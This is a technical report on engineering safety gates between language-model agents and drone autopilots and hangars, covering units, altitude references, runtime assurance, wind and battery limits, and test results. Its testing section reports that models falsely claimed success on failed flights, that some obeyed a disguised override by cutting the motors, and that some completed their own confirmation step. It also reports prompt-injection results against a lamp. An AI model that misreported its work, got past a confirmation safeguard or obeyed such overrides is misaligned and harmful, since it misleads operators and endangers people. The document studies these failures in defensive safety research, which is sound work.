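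Each parameter should have a type, a unit and a range. Yang (2026), in *Device Context Protocol*, describes a scheme that builds these into the list of commands for each device. It is the stricter scheme for small controllers that Ramos Silva and Burke cite for its results against prompt injection. Yang's example of a unit error is a user who asks a model to raise the temperature to 72, meaning Fahrenheit, and a model that sends 72 to a device that works in Celsius. In Yang's format, an invented command for heating the hangar could look like this:

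```yaml
- name: set_hangar_temperature
  params:
    target: { type: float, unit: celsius, range: [5, 25] }
  capability: hangar.climate
  dry_run: true
```

This shows the model that the unit is Celsius. If the model sends 72 anyway, the software rejects the call because 72 is out of range. The software also rejects any parameter that isn't on the list. The `capability` line names the permission the caller needs, and `dry_run` lets the agent find out what the command would do without carrying it out.

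Tool descriptions and results also need careful wording. DroneServer's tool for holding position has a one-line description that suggests a pause, but the call returns at once. Some models took it for a timed wait and reported holds of about ten seconds when the holds had lasted between 2.6 and 5.1 seconds. Models also treated a "success" reply from a movement command as proof of arrival, although it meant only that the autopilot had accepted the command. The launch tool in the pseudocode therefore returns "take-off started", and the agent must call another tool to check whether the drone is in the air.

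### Altitude references and units

A height is ambiguous without a starting point, and drone software uses several. Suppose the hangar stands 150 metres above sea level and the drone should fly 20 metres above it. Its target height is 170 metres from sea level, or 20 metres from home, the place where the autopilot sets its height to zero. Some commands measure downwards from home, which makes the target −20 metres. If a program sends 20 to a command that measures from sea level, the target is 130 metres underground.

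Ramos Silva and Burke made this kind of mistake five times in DroneServer's code, each time turning "20 metres above home" into a command to fly underground. In one case, home had moved, because the autopilot resets its zero height to wherever the drone last armed. For example, if the drone lands in a field 30 metres below the hangar and arms again there, "20 metres above home" is 10 metres below the hangar. The moving zero height caused four faults in the safety checks.

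Doing the height conversion in a single function fixed these faults. If every tool converts heights for itself, each new tool can introduce another error. With one function, an engineer has one piece of code to test, and the gate and the autopilot can't use different heights for the same flight.

It also helps to measure all heights from one reference point. The drone-delivery company DroneUp decided in its *ADR 0120 elevations* to use only heights above home, both for planning missions and for sending a drone to a location. ArduPilot's fence also uses heights above home, according to a reply in a forum thread started by Josephjj (2021). But because home can move, the gate should store the hangar's height above sea level and compare it with that of the autopilot's current home before each launch. On sloping ground, the gate also needs a terrain map, because legal height limits are usually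 measured from the ground below the drone.

Mismatched units cause similar faults. According to its documentation, the software library that DroneServer uses should return the remaining battery charge as a fraction from 0 to 1, but with one version of ArduPilot it returned 77.0 for a battery at 77%. DroneServer is supposed to send the drone home at 0.25, and a reading on the 0-to-100 scale would not fall that low until the battery was practically empty. Ramos Silva and Burke's code now converts the reading before using it, and an automated test covers both scales.

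A conversion function can choose the scale from the autopilot's name and version. It shouldn't infer the unit from the size of the number, because 0.8 could mean 80% or 0.8%. Putting the unit in the name of each wind setting, as in `gust_limit_mps`, makes it harder to type a limit in knots by mistake.

### Writing a useful refusal

DroneServer's refusals include the name of the rule the call broke, such as `geofence.polygon`, and a suggested remedy. A refusal for wind should also include the measured value and the threshold.

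Suppose the gauge is 2 metres above the ground and reads 8 m/s, and the stored fence mission flies at 40 metres. The drone's limit of 12 m/s at that height corresponds to 7.8 m/s at the gauge, so the gate refuses the launch:

```json
{
  "status": "refused",
  "aircraft": "in hangar",
  "rule": "wind.launch_limit",
  "measured": "8.0 m/s at the gauge, 4 seconds ago",
  "threshold": "7.8 m/s at the gauge for a 40 m flight",
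  "acceptable_if": [
    "the mission and its return height stay at or below 34 m",
    "the gauge stays below 6.5 m/s for 10 minutes"
  ]
}
```

The gate finds the 34 metres by turning the formula for wind and height around:

z = z_ref × (limit / reading)⁷ = 2 × (12 / 8)⁷ ≈ 34 m

Here z is the greatest height at which the estimated wind stays within the limit, and z_ref is the height of the gauge. The 6.5 m/s is the reset value of 10 m/s at 40 metres, converted to gauge height.

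If the site has a stored fence mission with a flight height and return height of 20 metres, the agent can now request that instead. The gate takes a new reading and runs every check again. If the gauge still shows 8 m/s, the estimated wind at 20 metres is about 11.1 m/s, and the gate allows the launch. If the camera needs to be at 40 metres, the agent can offer the operator a later time.

If the model saw only "launch failed," it would have to guess the cause and might try again. The line about the aircraft also makes the model less likely to wrongly tell the operator that the inspection is under way.

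Replanning doesn't help with every refusal. If the gauge has stopped sending data, changing the route or time won't help, so the message should include an instruction to ask the operator to check the gauge. *GAP* (2026), a draft standard for controlling what AI agents may do, has separate "deny" and "defer" outcomes. The gate should clearly deny a route outside the geofence, but it can defer a call made in high wind because the same call may be acceptable in an hour.

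The agent also needs a limit on how often it replans. *PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) presents a system for PX4 drones in which the model writes the whole plan at once and ordinary code carries it out. If a step fails, the code requests a new plan from the model, but only a limited number of times. Each request includes a fresh summary of the drone's state and surroundings, so the new plan uses current data. A fence agent might stop after three refusals and report to the operator.

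The gate should build its refusal messages from fixed templates. If it copied text from a maintenance log into a message, it could pass a prompt injection to the model. The message also shouldn't suggest raising a limit, since an agent trying to finish the job might look for a way to do that.

### How other systems arrange their checks

Several other projects put a check between a language model and a machine, but they check different things.

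| System | Where the check runs | What it checks | What happens to a bad call |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroneServer | Tool server | Permission, severity, height, speed, boundary and aircraft state | The server refuses it and suggests a remedy |
| Device Context Protocol | A program on the host computer, called the Bridge | Permission, type and range | The Bridge refuses it |
| SINT | A gateway in front of all the devices | Permission, severity, speed, force and boundary | The gateway refuses it or asks a person |
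| PEACE | A service between the plan and the autopilot | Height and boundary | The service adjusts the height or refuses the move |
| MAVProxy module | An add-on to ground-station software | Whether the user has turned on flight commands | Flight commands stay off by default |

None of these projects describes a wind or temperature limit on launching. The Device Context Protocol has ranges for values in the call, but wind speed isn't one of those values. A builder would have to add a separate check of the gauge reading to the Bridge.

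Yang designed the protocol for very small controllers, like one that might open a hangar's lid. The controller normally accepts any message that reaches it, because the Bridge does the checking. This keeps the controller cheap, but anyone who can connect to its cable can bypass the checks unless the builder turns on the optional signature for each message. The protocol also can't yet combine actions on several devices into one that either succeeds or fails as a whole, so the tool server has to handle a launch in which the lid opens but the drone then fails to start.

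The framework in *SINT Protocol* (2026) has four approval levels, from observing to committing to an action, and can send risky calls to a person for approval. According to the paper, too many approval requests could overburden operators. Unlike DroneServer's tokens, a SINT token is a signed permit that lists what an agent may do. It also contains limits such as speed and boundary, according to the project's entry in a tool directory, also titled *SINT Protocol*.

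The token is signed, so an agent can't change the limits in its own token. But if an operator lowers the wind limit from 12 to 10 m/s in November, a token issued in October might still contain the old value. A gate that used such tokens for wind should apply the lower of the token's limit and the limit in the current configuration. The wind reading itself should never be in the token, since it would soon be out of date.

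Each SINT log entry also contains a short code calculated from the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain of codes. Someone who controls the whole server could still recalculate the codes, so the copy on another machine remains useful.

When a call sets a height outside the limits, DroneServer refuses it, while PEACE changes the height to the nearest allowed value and carries on. Changing the height saves a round of replanning, but the drone then flies a route that nobody planned. If a call sets a height of 130 metres to clear a 125-metre mast and the service lowers it to 120, the drone could hit the mast. Refusing is safer for a fence inspection, and the gate has to refuse when the wind is over its limit, because it can't change the wind.

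Uysal and colleagues also found problems when one step of a plan depended on another, particularly with arming the drone and taking control of it. They conclude that each tool should set up its own preconditions instead of relying on the model to order the steps correctly. The launch function in the pseudocode follows this advice by opening the lid and arming the motors itself, though it can only check the wind.

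The *MAVProxy MCP module* lets an agent connect to an ArduPilot drone through MAVProxy, a ground-station program. Its developer intends it mainly for laboratory and simulation work. Loading the module doesn't open any network ports, and an agent can only read the drone's data until the user turns on flight commands. Another project, *mavlink-mcp*, recognises PX4 drones but does not fly them because its PX4 support isn't finished.

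A site's gate can use equally cautious defaults. If an operator adds a new drone and forgets to enter its wind limit, the gate should block its launch until someone enters the limit.

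## What should happen when conditions change in flight or a sensor fails?

While a drone is in its hangar, the gate can safely refuse any call it can't check. Once the drone is flying, a refusal leaves it in the air with a draining battery and may block the call that would have brought it back. In the simulated hospital flight, a misplaced geofence made DroneServer block the drone's return.

### Commands to keep available

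Without current data from a drone, DroneServer can't tell whether it is flying or parked. In that state, DroneServer accepts commands to land, hold or return but refuses take-offs and new movements. This rule works in both cases, because telling a parked drone to land and refusing a take-off command for a flying one are both harmless. Ramos Silva and Burke describe the accepted commands as those that recover the drone or reduce its energy, and the refused ones as those that add energy or start new motion.

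Energy here means the drone's energy from height and speed, which a crash would release. The rule is only a rough guide to risk. A returning drone may climb first, since DJI's default return height is 100 metres. Cutting the motors removes the energy fastest, but only by dropping the drone.

The same rule should apply when the wind reading is lost. If the hangar's gauge fails during the fence inspection, the gate should block the next launch and any new leg of the route, but still accept a command to return.

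Some responses must be automatic. DroneServer sends a drone home if its battery falls to 25% or it crosses the geofence, and lands it at 10% battery. The autopilot holds the flight plan, so the drone keeps flying if the server crashes. Only the server's monitoring and automatic actions stop, and they resume from the last saved checkpoint when it restarts. A builder who wants the drone to turn back in rising wind has to add a trip for that or turn on the autopilot's own.

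### Handing over to a simpler controller

Engineers often have to use controllers that they can't fully verify. In 2001, Lui Sha of the University of Illinois described one solution, the Simplex architecture. An unverified controller runs the machine as long as a simple, verified backup could still recover it. A monitor checks this and switches control to the backup just before recovery becomes impossible.

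In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a sorting example. A fast program that nobody can verify sorts a list, and a simple program checks the order. If the order is wrong or the fast program takes too long, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead. The user always gets a correct list, usually quickly.

A flight command is harder to check because there may be no way to tell whether it is right. Sha's monitor therefore tests only whether the aircraft would still be stable after carrying it out. The Boeing 777 works on this principle. Its normal controller is sophisticated, but it should stay within the limits of a simpler one based on the older 747's control laws.

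This approach is a form of runtime assurance, for which the standards body ASTM has a standard. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how an F-16 student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor called for the student to pull out. The automatic collision-avoidance system then levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

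On a drone site, the agent is the unverified controller, and the autopilot's return and landing functions are the backup. Like the gate, the monitor stays the same when the operator changes the language model. The gate acts only when a call arrives, but the monitor has to run throughout the flight because the wind can rise between calls.

### The switching condition

A drone can be within every limit when it is already too late to prevent a crash. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit the wall, but it can no longer brake in time.

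Let x be the drone's state, including its position, speed and battery charge. The constraint set contains every state that is within the limits now:

C_A = {x : φ(x) ≥ 0}

The safe set is the part of C_A from which the backup can keep the drone within the limits from then on:

C_S = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}

Here φ(x) is the margin before the drone breaks a limit, and h(x) is the margin before the backup can no longer prevent that. The monitor chooses the command u that reaches the aircraft:

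u = u_backup if h(x) < ε, and u = u_agent otherwise

The small positive margin ε makes the monitor switch slightly early. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to choose ε from how fast the state can change and how long the monitor waits between checks.

The designer also has to decide when the agent gets control back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor can hand control back once the system is safe and stable. That works for a drone that has stopped short of a boundary, because the agent can send it somewhere else. A drone that has turned back because of wind should keep returning until it lands. Otherwise it would head for the boundary again in every lull and use up its battery.

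### Stopping before a boundary

For a drone flying straight at a boundary, the margin is the distance to the boundary minus the distance it needs to stop:

h = D − v² / (2a)

D is the distance to the boundary. The second term is the stopping distance at speed v and deceleration a, which PX4 uses to space its two boundaries. At 15 m/s and 3 m/s², the stopping distance is 225 / 6, or 37.5 metres, so a drone 30 metres inside the boundary can't stop in time.

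A monitor that checks once a second has to allow for another 15 metres, the distance the drone covers between checks, so it must take over at 52.5 metres. If it checks 50 times a second, the extra distance is only 30 centimetres. This is a good reason to run the check in the autopilot, which can use PX4's inner boundary.

The formula also depends on the right value for a, the drone's deceleration. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that quick switching checks in general can be wrong if the calculations behind them are inaccurate, and overcautious if those calculations are too strict. If a tailwind reduces the drone's deceleration to 2 m/s², it needs about 56 metres to stop. An engineer can avoid underestimating this distance by always assuming 2 m/s², but the drone then loses about 19 metres of flying room at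 each boundary.

According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and only if the monitor and the backup both work. It can't save a drone with a broken propeller, and a false reading can make the monitor switch to the backup too late.

### When can the drone still get home?

Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, write that existing designs for backup controllers don't consider a real-time deadline for correcting the machine's course. For a returning drone, the battery sets that deadline. The time it needs is:

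t = d / (V − w)

Here d is the distance home, V is the drone's speed through the air and w is the headwind. The drone should turn back while this condition still holds:

T ≥ d / (V − w) + r

T is the flying time left in the battery, and r is the time reserved for landing and for reaching another site if the hangar is shut. The table assumes an airspeed of 15 m/s and 15 minutes of flying time left after subtracting the reserve.

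| Headwind | Speed over the ground | Time to fly 5 km home | Greatest distance it can return from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 15 m/s | 5.6 minutes | 13.5 km |
| 8 m/s | 7 m/s | 11.9 minutes | 6.3 km |
| 10 m/s | 5 m/s | 16.7 minutes | 4.5 km |
| 12 m/s | 3 m/s | 27.8 minutes | 2.7 km |

An interlock that triggers a return when wind reaches 12 m/s may be enough for a drone 500 metres away, which can return in under three minutes, but it acts far too late for a drone 5 km away. The interlock therefore has to use distance and remaining energy as well as wind speed.

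A fixed battery level for sending a drone home isn't always enough to get it there. Consider a hypothetical drone that can fly for 40 minutes on a full battery and is 5 km out when DroneServer sends it home at 25%. It has ten minutes left, which is plenty in still air. Against an 8 m/s headwind, it covers only about 2.5 km before the battery reaches 10% and the server makes it land, 2.5 km from the hangar.

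DJI uses a better rule for the Matrice 4D. The drone starts its return when the battery has just enough charge to reach home. If someone cancels the return, the drone lands when it has only enough charge left to descend. But DJI warns that the estimate can be inaccurate if the return height is very different from the current height, because the wind differs between the two heights.

The estimate is most sensitive to wind when the headwind is close to the drone's airspeed. A rise from 8 to 9 m/s adds two minutes to the 5 km return, while a rise from 12 to 13 m/s adds 14 minutes. The interlock should therefore use the higher of the measured and forecast winds, and the reserve should grow with the wind.

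Returning at a lower height, as DJI advises, can save a lot of time. If the wind is 12 m/s at 100 metres, the power law gives about 10.1 m/s at 30 metres. At that height, the return takes about 17 minutes instead of 28, as long as no trees or masts are in the way.

The tool server should also apply the return condition before launch, using the farthest point of the route and the strongest wind in the forecast. This is especially important with a DJI hangar, because a drone that loses its control link will try to fly home even if the headwind is too strong. The message that starts a task has a field for what the drone does when it loses the link, but DJI currently fixes the value at returning, even though hovering and landing are also listed as options.

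### Return, hold, land or divert

Returning is usually best, but other actions make sense when the wind, the battery or the hangar rules it out.

| Action | When to use it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The drone can reach the hangar with its reserve intact, and the hangar can receive it | The headwind rises and the battery runs out on the way |
| Hold | The problem should pass soon, such as a cover that is still opening | The drone uses the energy it needs to get home |
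| Fly to an alternate site | The hangar is shut or out of reach, and the drone can reach a site that someone has checked | People or vehicles have moved onto the site |
| Land at once | The drone can't reach any prepared site or can't trust its position | It comes down on a road, on water or near people |

Holding needs a time limit. In the table's example, a drone 5 km away in an 8 m/s headwind has 15 minutes available and needs 11.9 to return, so it can hold for about three minutes before it has to leave. In wind above its rating, it may not be able to hold position at all.

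An alternate landing site next to the hangar helps if the cover jams, but in a headwind it is no easier to reach than the hangar. The operator can reduce this problem by preparing another site on the far side of the route. Even if the autopilot limits ground speed to 15 m/s, the drone can reach a site 5 km downwind in under six minutes.

DJI also supports planned flights from one hangar to another less than 15 km away. The operator can't take live control during such a flight, so the second hangar doesn't replace a prepared landing site.

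Ordinary code can make this choice:

```python
def choose_landing(drone, hangar, alternate_sites):
    if not drone.position_is_reliable:
        return "land here"

    if (hangar.can_receive and
            drone.time_left >= time_to(hangar) + reserve):
        return "return to hangar"

    for site in alternate_sites:            # best site first
        if drone.time_left >= time_to(site) + reserve:
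            return "fly to " + site.name

    return "land here"
```

If the tool server runs this code, it needs a working link to the drone. Before launch, it should also give the autopilot an alternate landing site and a return height to use if the link fails. DJI's hangar similarly sets the alternate landing point before it sets the home point and starts the route.

The tool server has to keep monitoring the drone after the return begins. DJI's software reports when a drone aborts a return, for example because it has no satellite signal or is surrounded by obstacles. The server should alert a person when it receives this report, because the model may have already told the operator that the drone is on its way home.

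### Keeping the drone and hangar in step

The drone and the hangar can each follow their own rules and still conflict. DroneServer has a single table of allowed changes between mission phases, and it refuses and logs any others. A site with a hangar can extend this idea by treating the drone and hangar as one system.

| Drone | Hangar cover | Allowed next step | Commands to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
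| Parked, motors off | Closed | Open the cover after the launch checks pass | Arm, take off |
| Parked, motors off | Fully open | Take off after the second wind check, or close the cover | Take off without an alternate site |
| Flying | Open or closed | Continue, hold, return or divert | Force the cover closed |
| Returning | Closed or opening | Open the cover while the drone waits at a safe height | Descend to the pad, close the cover |
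| Returning | Jammed or locked | Fly to the alternate site | Return to the hangar |
| Landing | Fully open | Touch down, or climb away and divert | Move the cover |
| On the pad, motors running | Fully open | Stop the motors | Close the cover |
| At an alternate site | Any | A person inspects and collects it | Take off remotely |
| Unknown | Any | Check the sensors and camera | Launch, move the cover |

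If the agent calls the drone home while the hangar cover is jammed, the tool server should send the drone to the alternate site and report the change. In other cases, refusing a command is better than altering it, but here a refusal would leave the drone in the air, using up its battery.

DJI's hangar opens its cover for take-off and landing and closes it during the flight. A closed cover is therefore normal while the drone is away, but the hangar must still be able to open it. DJI provides a backup battery so that the drone can land after a power cut. The battery doesn't power charging or air conditioning, so the tool server should block new launches until mains power returns.

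When the drone begins to land, DJI's software checks the hangar. If the cover has failed to open, the drone goes to the alternate site. If the hangar and drone have lost contact, the drone descends to 5 metres above the ground and hovers, then goes to the alternate site when its battery is low. Without an alternate site, it hovers until the battery is too low and then descends wherever it is, which may be onto the closed hangar.

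The stop button on a DJI hangar also locks the cover. According to the Dock 3 manual, a drone already in flight finishes its task before diverting, so a technician who presses the button can't assume the drone will land soon.

Closing the cover on a parked drone can cause damage too. During a normal close, DJI's system turns the propellers slowly to keep them clear of the cover. FlightHub 2 has a forced close for when the hangar can't detect a drone, but DJI warns that using it with a drone on the pad can damage the propellers and the cover. The agent shouldn't have the forced-close command, because it would have to judge from a camera image whether the pad was empty.

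The tool server should process commands for each drone and hangar one at a time. Otherwise, a command to close the cover could pass its check just before the drone turns back, then take effect as the drone arrives. After a restart, the server should read the cover and aircraft sensors again, because its checkpoint may be out of date.

### Frozen, missing and disagreeing sensors

All these decisions depend on sensors, and a wrong reading is often harder to handle than a missing one. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes a laboratory system that used a camera to locate test cars, which sometimes collided. Crenshaw changed the camera software to report its confidence in each position, and the system then stopped any car whose position was too uncertain. In trials, the software reported the cars correctly at least 99% of the time.

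A drone system can attach the same kind of information to a wind reading, but its response must depend on whether the drone has taken off.

| Fault | How to detect it | Before launch | In flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing reading | The last measurement is too old | Refuse | Use a cautious estimate and return |
| Frozen reading | The value stays exactly the same while the wind should vary | Refuse | Ignore that gauge and return |
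| Disagreement | Two gauges differ by more than their normal error | Refuse until someone finds the cause | Use the higher wind to decide when to turn back |

A stuck wind gauge can pass the age check by sending the same value with a new time stamp. Real wind varies from second to second, so a gauge that reports exactly 6.2 m/s for a minute has probably failed. A reading of zero is harder to judge, because a gauge jammed by ice gives the same reading as a working one on a calm day. If the reading stays at zero while the forecast is 8 m/s, the gate should block launches until a second gauge or a person confirms that the air is calm.

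This test doesn't suit temperature, which can stay the same for several minutes. The gate can instead compare the hangar's outdoor sensor with a second one nearby, but a sensor inside the heated cabin would give a misleading comparison.

The landing code above can also mishandle missing data. If the remaining flight time is NaN, every comparison is false and the code lands the drone at once, perhaps over a road. Instead, the code should take the last good value and subtract the time since then. If the battery had 18 minutes left and the data stopped two minutes ago, the code should assume no more than 16 minutes. For wind, it can use the higher of the last good reading and the forecast.

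Two working wind gauges can give different readings. If one is 2 metres above the ground and reads 7 m/s, the power law predicts about 8.8 m/s for another at 10 metres. The gate should correct the readings for height before comparing them, and average them over a minute or so because a gust reaches each gauge at a different time.

With two gauges, the gate can use the higher reading. With three, it can use the middle one, so that a single bad gauge can't determine the result. Suppose, using invented fault rates, that each gauge reads too low on 1 in 200 launch requests in dangerous wind and too high on 1 in 200 in safe wind. If the faults are independent, the results are as follows.

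| Arrangement | Dangerous launches allowed | Safe launches refused |
|---|---|---|
| One gauge | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| Two gauges, higher reading | 1 in 40,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| Three gauges, middle reading | About 1 in 13,400 | About 1 in 13,400 |

Two gauges are enough for most launch checks, because a false alarm only delays an inspection. Three are more useful in flight, where a false alarm could make a drone land in a field unnecessarily. A site with only two can bring the drone home if either gauge shows too much wind, and require both to agree before wind alone triggers an emergency landing. The drone's tilt is also evidence, because a drone that has to lean steeply to stay in place is in strong wind whatever the hangar gauges show.

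If one of the three gauges fails, the gate should switch to the higher of the other two readings and alert the operator. Without that alert, a site could run for months on two gauges while the operator believed it had three.

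## How well have such gates worked in tests?

Most of the measured evidence comes from one study, in which Ramos Silva and Burke ran DroneServer through more than 1,000 simulated flights and a few dozen real ones. Its gate blocked every attempt to fly out of the permitted area, but some models got past the confirmation step, a weaker safeguard.

### How the DroneServer trials worked

The main tests used eleven model configurations from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 5, and Grok 4.20 both with and without its reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem in text before it answers. Each configuration attempted eight missions, five times on ArduPilot and five times on PX4. These were software-in-the-loop tests, in which the real autopilot code flies a simulated aircraft.

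Six of the missions were ordinary jobs, such as flying a square or changing a setting, and two tested safety. A script sent the model one fixed request in plain English, then issued no flight commands and only stopped trials that ran too long or cost too much. Ramos Silva and Burke scored 863 of the 880 trials and left out the other 17, mostly because of faults in their own test equipment.

They scored each trial from the aircraft's telemetry and the server's log, not from the model's account. Across all their tests, including smaller sets with other models, the models reported success in half of the 123 failed trials. Some of these false reports started with the server. One bug made it report a mission as complete when the aircraft had never flown the route, and the models often repeated the message.

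A gate could get a perfect safety record by refusing every command, so results on ordinary missions matter too. On ArduPilot, the eleven configurations succeeded in 76% to 100% of these trials, and eight reached at least 90%. On PX4, they succeeded in 60% to 100%, and seven reached at least 90%. A fixed script with no language model also passed every mission it could run through the same server, so the gate did not make those missions impossible.

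Models often recovered when the server rejected a call or a call failed. In ordinary missions where this happened, they finished the job in 46 of 67 trials on ArduPilot and 39 of 74 on PX4.

### The boundary trials

One of the safety missions was to fly 50 kilometres north, far outside the permitted area. Testing eleven configurations five times each on two autopilots gave 110 trials. In 48 of them, the model declined in its reply and never sent the command. In the other 62, it tried to make the flight, and the gate blocked it every time.

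Ramos Silva and Burke's main score counts both outcomes as a pass, which makes sense for measuring whether the aircraft stayed safe. But the model declined in 48 trials, leaving the gate nothing to check, so only 62 trials tested the gate. Newer models might decline in a very different share of trials, while the gate's check would stay the same.

In another mission, which produced more varied destinations, the model had to find the nearest hospital with Google Maps, fly there and return. The server refused every location outside the boundary, including some that Google Maps had supplied.

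The gate has also been tested in a few flights with real aircraft. While an ArduPilot quadcopter was flying inside a netted cage, the model commanded it to fly towards a point 30 metres outside the boundary. The gate blocked the command, and the drone held its position and landed normally. The next day, Ramos Silva and Burke filmed the gate blocking more commands on both an ArduPilot and a PX4 aircraft. These flights show that the check also works outside a simulator, but there were too few to give a failure rate.

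### When a model can confirm its own command

Ramos Silva and Burke also wrote 29 test cases that attack the gate directly, without a language model. They include forged and expired confirmation tokens, out-of-range targets, calls repeated too quickly and an attempt to switch off the autopilot's own boundary. Ramos Silva and Burke specified the correct outcome for each case in advance. In four cases the gate should allow the call, so that a gate that blocked everything would not pass. The gate gave the correct outcome in all 29.

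In the second safety mission, a request disguised as an authorised override told a language model to cut the motors, climb to 5,000 metres and erase the flight logs. Ramos Silva and Burke call this a prompt injection, but the model received the text as the operator's own request. Models might respond differently if the same text appeared in a maintenance log.

Grok 4.20 showed the clearest contrast. It cut the simulated motors in all ten trials with reasoning off and refused in all ten with reasoning on. Such a large difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the result covers only one model and one malicious request.

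Reasoning did not protect every model. In a smaller set of tests, with one trial per mission, the reasoning model Qwen3-235B-thinking also cut the motors. The server rejected its dangerous calls at first, but the model kept trying and eventually completed the confirmation step. A much smaller model running on a laptop did the same.

The trial in which GPT-5.2 cut the motors through the emergency stop now counts as a pass in the published results. Ramos Silva and Burke changed the score because the model had refused the attack in its reply and the missing confirmation was their server's fault. The new score may be a fair judgment of the model, but the gate still failed, because the command went through.

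The fixed limits on altitude, speed and position held throughout. The server refused the climb to 5,000 metres whatever else the model sent, and it rejected every approval code the model made up. The confirmation step failed because the model can read the token required for confirmation.

A confirmation step is not a physical limit if the agent can complete it on its own. In a 13 m/s wind, the gate should block the launch and issue no confirmation token.

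### How much do 62 blocked flights prove?

A gate that blocks 62 dangerous commands out of 62 could still have a fault that appears only occasionally. Statisticians can calculate how high the failure rate could plausibly be. If the gate fails on a fraction p of demands, and the demands are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n demands is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

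p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true failure rate were higher than about 4.7%, a run of 62 successes in 62 demands would happen less than one time in 20.

| Demands with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 62 | 4.7% |
| 110 | 2.7% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The bound shows how little a short run of successes can rule out, but it does not estimate how often the gate fails. At the invented site, where an agent requests a launch in excessive wind 20 times a year, a failure rate of 4.7% would allow almost one unsafe launch a year. The ten refusals by Grok 4.20 with reasoning on are even weaker evidence, since they are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 26%.

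The 2.7% figure uses all 110 boundary trials, so it measures the models and the gate together. It applies only if future models decline as often as the eleven tested models did overall. An operator normally uses one model, which may decline almost always or almost never, so 4.7% is the better figure for the gate.

The 4.7% figure applies only to demands like the ones in the test. All 62 came from the same request, for a point 50 kilometres away. The gate's code should give the same answer each time it receives the same input, so the trials were closer to one test repeated 62 times than to 62 different tests. The true failure rate for that request is probably far below 4.7%.

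The failure rate could be far higher for a different request. Suppose the code measures the boundary from the wrong starting point and is off by 20 metres. It would still block a target 50 kilometres away every time, but it could allow a target 10 metres outside the boundary every time. Ramos Silva and Burke found altitude mistakes of this kind in their own code. The mistakes did not occur at random, so repeating an easy test would not have revealed them.

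The bound would be meaningful for a real site only if the tests sampled the demands that site will face. For wind, these include readings just above the limit, gusts that arrive while the hangar is opening, and frozen gauges. A few well-chosen cases near the limit can reveal more than hundreds of launches in an obvious storm.

### How strong is the DroneServer evidence?

Ramos Silva and Burke built the gate, wrote the attacks and scored the results. They acknowledge that no outside team tried to break it and that their 29 cases cover only attacks they could think of. Six of the cases check that faults found earlier by an automated review have not come back. The review tool had not written the code it examined, but it ran under the authors' supervision in the same AI development environment.

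They also changed four scoring or test settings after some flights, and each change made passing easier. For example, they increased the distance at which a drone counted as having arrived from 15 to 20 metres, to match the distance the server gave the models. This lowered the overall failure rate by only 0.3 percentage points, and none of the four changes affected the boundary mission.

The study is more credible than a typical demonstration for three reasons. Ramos Silva and Burke published the code, prompts and record of each trial, so other researchers can repeat the work. They also reported the motor cuts and their own server's faults in detail. Finally, the boundary result has a simple explanation, since ordinary code compared a position with a fixed area.

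The main weakness of the evidence is that nearly all the safety trials took place in simulation. On real aircraft, Ramos Silva and Burke found a fault that their gate could not detect. Nearby electronics had warmed the ArduPilot drone's barometer, which estimates height from air pressure, by about 10 °C. At take-off, air from the propellers cooled it, and each degree of cooling added a false 0.5 to 0.9 metres to the height estimate.

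The autopilot responded by descending, while the displayed height stayed steady. If the barometer cooled by 5 °C, the height error would be 2.5 to 4.5 metres, on a flight with a 3-metre ceiling. The PX4 aircraft had a different fault, which caused a height error in the opposite direction. In either case, an altitude check can compare its numbers correctly and still give the wrong result, because the height reading is wrong.

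### Tests of other gates

Yang tested the Device Context Protocol on a smart lamp instead of a drone. The lamp had three tools, which set its brightness, changed its text label and restarted it. Yang gave five models 60 prompts designed to cause bad calls, ran each prompt three times, and collected 675 tool calls. He then ran the same calls through several checking systems and counted how many each rejected before anything reached the lamp.

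The clearest result concerns permissions. The Device Context Protocol rejected all 138 calls in which the models tried to restart the lamp without permission. The Model Context Protocol's ordinary schema check rejected none of them, because it has no record of what each caller may do.

The protocol rejected 125 of 160 prompt-injection calls (78%). In 153 of the calls, the model tried to put the planted text into the lamp's label. The protocol stopped 118 of these because the text was too long or had the wrong form, but the other 35 got through and changed the label. In the remaining seven calls, the model tried to restart the lamp, and the protocol blocked every attempt.

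The protocol rejected only 11% of calls in the out-of-range category because the models had usually corrected the number themselves. For example, when asked to set the brightness to 200%, they mostly sent 100, which was within range. A range check can't show whether 100 was what the user needed.

In Yang's first run, the protocol rejected 30% of 295 injection calls. He then added limits on the length and form of text, and the rate on the same calls rose to 50%. The 78% comes from the final, larger set. Because Yang fixed faults that the tests revealed, the final score may be too high for attacks that nobody has tried yet. He also excluded prompts where the model made no call, so his percentages measure how often the checks reject an injection call, not how often an attack succeeds overall.

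Uysal and colleagues tested PEACE with PX4 in simulation, using 108 plain-English prompts, eight of which asked for something unsafe. They call the experiments preliminary and give no success rates. They report that the safety layer stopped actions that would have broken the height limit or crossed the boundary, and that these refusals could make the whole mission fail. Even if the safety layer had blocked all eight unsafe prompts, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 31%.

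According to Ramos Silva and Burke, the measurements in *SINT Protocol* cover delay but include no attacks and no tests on real robots.

| System | Test setting | Main result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroneServer | Simulated drones, with a few real flights | Blocked 62 of 62 flights beyond the boundary | All 62 came from the same request |
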